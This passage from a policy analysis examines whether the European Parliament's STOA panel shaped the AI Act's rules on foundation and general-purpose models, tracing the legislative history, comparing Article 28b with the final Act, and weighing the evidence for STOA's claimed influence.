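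In a further search on generative AI and journalism, the analysts found three main worries. AI might replace journalists, as when the German newspaper *Bild* announced 200 job cuts. It might damage the credibility of news by producing convincing falsehoods. It might also violate people's rights by inventing facts about them. The story that received the most attention was an agreement allowing ChatGPT to summarise news from *Bild*'s publisher, Axel Springer.

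The analysts drew two conclusions that go beyond this evidence. Warnings from technology experts peaked in spring 2023, before most of the political reactions, and the analysts took this as a sign that the experts had helped to trigger regulation. But the Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier. The analysts also reported "vast societal agreement" on the need to regulate generative AI, but news articles show whom journalists quote and what editors consider important. Only a survey could show whether society agrees.

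A much larger follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence. A data-driven analysis* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), draws on articles published between January 2022 and July 2025. It covers 293,729 from mainstream media worldwide and 4,813 from "unverified sources", which EU officials or fact-checkers had identified as possible spreaders of false information. Mainstream outlets published fewer than 1,000 articles a month in 2022 and about twelve times as many by June 2023. They most often presented generative AI as an economic or policy matter, while the unverified sources put more weight on security and defence.

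The search terms make the totals less reliable than they look. The printed list does not include "ChatGPT", so the search could miss articles that named only the product. The Greek list includes the general term for artificial intelligence, which probably explains why one of the main "generative AI" stories of May 2023 was about Greece using AI to find undeclared swimming pools.

A machine-learning program classed the tone of most mainstream coverage as positive and less than 30% as negative. But many of the positive headlines were about investments and prizes for start-ups, and many of the negative ones were about insolvencies. So the program was measuring, at least in part, whether business was going well rather than whether journalists approved of the technology. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues described the unverified sources as more polarised, although the program had classed the largest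 share of those sources' articles as neutral.

### Music, citizens and journalists

STOA has since turned to particular uses of the technology, holding a workshop on music on 4 November 2025. François Pachet, a former director of Spotify's research lab, gave the keynote, "Music and AI: Is the problem solved?" (STOA, 2025). Before the workshop, the European Science-Media Hub interviewed him for *European AI music* (2025) about AI's role in human creativity now that software can generate a song in minutes.

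On 9 June 2026, the day before the workshop on research integrity, STOA held a workshop on whether AI tools could help citizens understand and influence EU policy. Many Europeans find Brussels distant and complicated, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Civic AI* (2026). The participants discussed which tools might help and under what conditions.

Later that month the Hub devoted its sixth summer school for young science journalists and content creators to AI. STOA's Chair, Christian Ehler, opened the four-day event, and Gálvez introduced a closing debate on what the AI Act and the Digital Services Act mean for the media. The European Science-Media Hub's *ESMH Summer School 2026* (2026) describes the practical sessions, including some on using AI to gather and verify news, write, and make images. In another session, the German journalist Svea Eckert taught participants to report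 on AI without uncritical enthusiasm or alarmism.

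## How far STOA's work reached the AI Act's rules on foundation models

STOA held its first workshop on generative AI on 7 November 2023, five months after Parliament voted for rules on foundation models and a month before negotiators reached the final deal. STOA could still have influenced those rules early on through its older work on AI, or late in the process through Members in touch with the negotiators.

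### How the models came into the law

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 classified AI systems by their use and had no specific provisions on general-purpose AI. The Council was the first institution to add some. Its position of 6 December 2022 extended the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Commission was to work out the details later, and a provider could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. ChatGPT had been released only six days before ministers agreed this position, so it cannot have been the reason for it.

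Early in 2023, a draft of the AI Act in Parliament classed as high-risk any system that turns limited human input into complex text that could pass for a person's work, unless a person reviewed the text and someone took legal or editorial responsibility for it. In *Legal and Ethical Aspects of ChatGPT*, the website AI-Regulation quoted the draft and listed the writing aid Grammarly among the products it would cover. Because the draft still classified products by their purpose, it would have put heavy duties on fairly harmless writing aids, while the developer of a model with no stated purpose might have escaped them.

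By mid-March Parliament's two rapporteurs, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, had circulated a first set of duties for general-purpose AI itself. On 13 April Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported that the law would certainly cover models such as ChatGPT, but that it was still unclear how. The committees postponed a vote planned for 26 April because of ChatGPT and similar systems, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*.

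The internal market and civil liberties committees adopted the rapporteurs' joint report on 11 May. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, and Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024.

### Article 28b and the final duties

Parliament set out its requirements for developers of foundation models in a new Article 28b. Developers had to meet them before putting a model on the market, even if it was open-source or part of another product. Developers of models for generative AI also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

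The final Act still regulates the model as well as its uses, but it divides models into two tiers. Providers of every GPAI model have some documentation and copyright duties. Heavier duties apply only to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to be that capable.

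| Subject | Article 28b, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | All developers identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy | Only developers of systemic-risk models assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Testing | All developers test for performance and safety, for example with independent experts | Only developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by simulated attacks |
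| Training data | All developers check sources for suitability and bias | Developers describe the data and any checks for bias in their documentation |
| Documentation | All developers inform companies that build on the model | The same, but open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk |
| Energy | All developers work to reduce energy use | Developers document known or estimated energy use |
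| Registration | All developers enter models in an EU database | Developers notify the Commission of systemic-risk models |
| Copyright | Developers of generative models summarise protected training material | All developers summarise their training content and adopt a copyright policy |
| Illegal output | Developers of generative models build in safeguards | No specific duty |

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

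The final Act therefore keeps Parliament's principle but drops much of the substance. Developers of models below the threshold don't have to look for risks to health or fundamental rights before release, as they would have under Parliament's version. The final copyright duty, however, is broader than Parliament's because it covers all training content and all GPAI models.

### STOA's case

Legislators need to know what a technology can do, which experts to ask and what objections to expect. An advisory body that has taught them these things for years can shape a law, but its influence may not be traceable to any particular article because legislators seldom copy rules from studies.

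There is some evidence that STOA had influence of this kind. By October 2023 it had issued more than 30 publications on AI. According to STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022), its Centre for AI helped Members follow the Act in 2021. That year STOA also made a podcast with the OECD, featuring Deirdre Clune, who negotiated the Act for the EPP in the internal market committee, and the policy researcher Andrea Renda. Renda later co-wrote one of the proposals on general-purpose AI that STOA summarised in 2023.

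STOA wrote in its chapter of EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence. Opportunities, Risks and Policy Challenges* (2023) that its findings had "informed and fed into" Members' work. It said this was especially relevant to Parliament's special committee on AI and to the committees leading on the Act. It counted the legal affairs committee among the leading ones, but that committee only gave an opinion on the bill. The claim is believable, partly because it is modest enough that a single widely read study could make it true.

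The later claim of a "crucial role" needs much more evidence, since it implies that the Act would have been noticeably different without STOA. Filote and Furman cited no article, amendment or study on AI to support it. Their post looked back at STOA's achievements and ahead to a new term, so they had strong reason to present its work favourably. The same applies to the European Science-Media Hub's video *STOA’s key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament’s legislative term*, which credits STOA with "feeding the discussions" on the Act. According to its minutes, the panel asked in January 2024 for videos on the term's highlights to promote on social media, and this is probably one of them.

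STOA is more restrained on its current web page, *AI-related activities*. It credits Parliament, and the special committee in particular, with being at the forefront of AI regulation, and says that it has itself looked at AI "from very early on". *How has Parliament responded to the rise of artificial intelligence?* (2024), by Parliament's research service (EPRS), does not mention STOA in its account of how Parliament shaped the rules on GPAI. The omission is only weak evidence against STOA's influence, because the article is short and deals with Parliament's power over other institutions rather than its sources of advice.

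### An early warning

The best evidence of STOA's influence on these rules dates from well before ChatGPT. In 2020 the panel appointed an International Advisory Board of academics, company representatives, campaigners and others, chaired by Eva Kaili. On 24 June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the board discussed it with STOA's Members. Boucher and Pierer (2021) summarised the discussion in *STOA meets its International Advisory Board to discuss the Artificial Intelligence Act*. One point raised was that focusing on specific applications could be "a missed opportunity to address general purpose AI", which might become increasingly important.

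This was a good forecast, made five months before the first Council draft to mention general-purpose AI. Other remarks at the meeting also anticipated the arguments of 2023. Participants wanted the Act to separate the responsibilities of those who develop an AI system from those who deploy it, and feared that open-source work would be discouraged if it did not. They expected fixed lists of techniques and high-risk uses to go out of date quickly. Some called for independent auditors, because a company that assesses its own system has a conflict of interest.

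Boucher and Pierer's summary covers the point about general-purpose AI in one sentence, which doesn't name the speaker or suggest what the law should require. The board was also addressing STOA's Members, so somebody would have had to take the idea to the committees drafting the amendments.

Kaili was well placed to do so. In March 2022 she tabled amendments to the bill in the industry committee, which was preparing an opinion for the lead committees. Parltrack lists them in *50 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2021/0106(COD)* (2022), and lists those of another panel member, Ivo Hristov, in *45 Amendments of Ivo HRISTOV related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Both lists begin with amendment 130, to the Act's first recital, so the two Members seem to have worked together.

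Amendment 130 shows how hard it is to trace influence. It would have inserted the word "trustworthy" before "artificial intelligence" and added the environment to the interests that the Act protects. The final recital includes both ideas, but the Commission had promoted "trustworthy AI" since 2019, and many other MEPs wanted the law to mention the environment. Even if Kaili or Hristov also proposed rules on general-purpose AI, a claim of influence would still need evidence that Article 28b drew on those proposals a year later, after Kaili had left the panel.

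### Panel members on the lead committees

Two STOA members, Maria Grapini of Romania and Maria Manuel Leitão Marques of Portugal, were among the internal market committee's four vice-chairs when it voted on the Act. *Science and Technology Options Assessment*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on iiab.live, lists both as panel members in spring 2023, and the same site's *Committees of the European Parliament* lists them as vice-chairs. Both were Social Democrats, like Benifei, so they could have raised STOA's work with him in their political group as well as in committee.

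The rapporteurs and the other groups' negotiators work out a bill's text, while committee vice-chairs stand in for the chair at meetings. Neither of the AI Act's rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, was on the STOA panel. Nor was Eva Maydell, who drafted the industry committee's opinion, although she had joined the discussion at STOA's annual lecture in 2021. Marion Walsmann represented the legal affairs committee on the panel, according to European Parliament minutes (2022), but that committee had only an advisory role in the bill.

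So STOA had access to the people writing the law. This is weak evidence of influence, because these Members also heard from their own staff, their political groups, national governments and lobbyists. Their dual membership would be stronger evidence if one of them had tabled an amendment drawn from a STOA paper.

### What Members could read before the vote

STOA's published studies contained little on foundation models. Boucher's 2020 study had no category for them, and the 2022 study of the draft Act compared the duties of public and private bodies. The deepfake study was closer to generative AI, but it covered fake videos and how they spread, not the duties of developers of general-purpose models. It is more likely to have influenced the Act's rules on labelling deepfakes than its rules on foundation models, though the Commission had proposed a transparency duty for deepfakes three months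 before the study came out.

STOA appears to have published no study, note or workshop report on ChatGPT before Parliament's vote. Under the tag "chatgpt", its European Science-Media Hub has only one item from that period, a media review of 41 science and technology stories dated 15 February 2023. The Hub's first interview on the subject, *Prof. Mike S. Schäfer on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* (Hoyos Flight, 2023), appeared on 12 July, four weeks after the vote, and was about science communication. EPTA began its joint project on generative AI in May, the month of the committee vote, and published in October.

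Other parts of EPRS were quicker. In March 2023 Cesluk-Grajewski (2023) produced an overview of ChatGPT and general-purpose AI for Members. On 30 March, six weeks before the committees voted, the Members' Research Service published a short note by Tambiama Madiega, *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023). Madiega explained that developers make general-purpose models available to other companies through online interfaces or as open source, and that those companies build products on them. He also described the loophole for models without an intended purpose and the academics' proposals for closing it. The note counts ChatGPT among "AGI technologies", a term that researchers mostly reserved for machines as versatile as people, but this flaw hardly affects its account of the legal problem.

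Much of STOA's EPTA chapter repeats this note. The passages on the risks of language models, the loophole in the Act and the academics' remedies are almost word for word. STOA credited an "EPRS briefing" after the passage on risks but not after the others. It also used Madiega's summary of the debate to answer EPTA's question about the lessons from technology assessment. One of STOA's few changes made the text less accurate. Madiega had called the Future of Life Institute one of "a number of stakeholders", but STOA described the institute's demands as "scientific opinions".

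The chapter's most useful pages for a legislator therefore came from the Members' Research Service, and Members had been able to read them since March. If any paper by Parliament's researchers affected Article 28b, it was much more likely to be Madiega's note than anything by STOA. But the rapporteurs had circulated their first proposed duties two weeks before the note appeared, so its most likely use was to help other Members understand a debate already under way.

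### The last weeks of negotiation

STOA's autumn texts and workshop came too late to influence Parliament's position, but before the final compromise. In mid-November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct rather than binding rules for foundation models. A firm recommendation from Parliament's own science panel might have helped its negotiators at that point.

STOA did not recommend a position to the negotiators. The October note on consciousness did not address the dispute, and the EPTA chapter listed the academics' options without choosing between them. According to García Higuera, the Commission's Yordanka Ivanova explained the institutions' positions to the audience at the workshop, so information about the negotiations mainly went from the negotiators to STOA.

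The workshop's second panel asked for independent audits. The final Act does not require them for GPAI models. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate their models, but may do so themselves. This is also weaker than Article 28b, which had named independent experts as one way to test a model.

### Stronger influences

ChatGPT's sudden popularity appears to have been the clearest influence on Parliament, since it led the committees to rethink their text and postpone their vote. But publicity cannot explain what the new rules required, or the Council's text, which made general-purpose AI a subject for the final negotiations whatever Parliament did.

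Academics and campaigners supplied more of the rules' content than STOA did. The Future of Life Institute was pressing for rules on general-purpose AI by May 2022. The final Act's upper tier resembles the separate risk category that Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed in February 2023. But the Act's monitoring of systemic risk also had a precedent in the Digital Services Act, which the negotiators knew well and could have borrowed from directly.

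Researchers also reached Parliament directly. CLAIRE's *Beyond ChatGPT* describes an event that a group of research networks and civil society organisations held in a Parliament building on 25 May 2023, between the committee and plenary votes. The event was about how Europe could get ahead in generative AI.

Industry probably had more effect on what Parliament lost. Large American developers argued that duties should fall mainly on companies that use a model for high-risk purposes. The French start-up Mistral AI and its German rival Aleph Alpha opposed strict rules on the models, and their governments took a similar position in November. The final text has light duties for most models and exemptions for open-source ones, which suited Mistral in particular. Governments had their own industrial reasons to want this, so it is hard to say how much difference the lobbying made.

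### Advice that leaves no record

Some of STOA's influence may have been informal. A panel member can pass on an argument in conversation, and a negotiator's assistant can call the secretariat with a technical question. Such contacts are common in Parliament and could matter a good deal in a hurried negotiation. The lack of a record does not rule them out, but it does not support the word "crucial" either, because any adviser in Parliament could claim the same unrecorded influence.

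Better evidence could exist, such as an amendment that cites a STOA paper in its written justification or uses wording that first appeared in one. Panel minutes from January to June 2023 might also record a discussion of foundation models or a request for help from a lead committee. The minutes of January 2024 contain no item on the Act, but the negotiators had already reached a deal by then. Benifei, Tudorache and their staff could give the most valuable testimony, because they know which papers and people they relied on in the eight weeks between the first draft of the duties and the committee vote.
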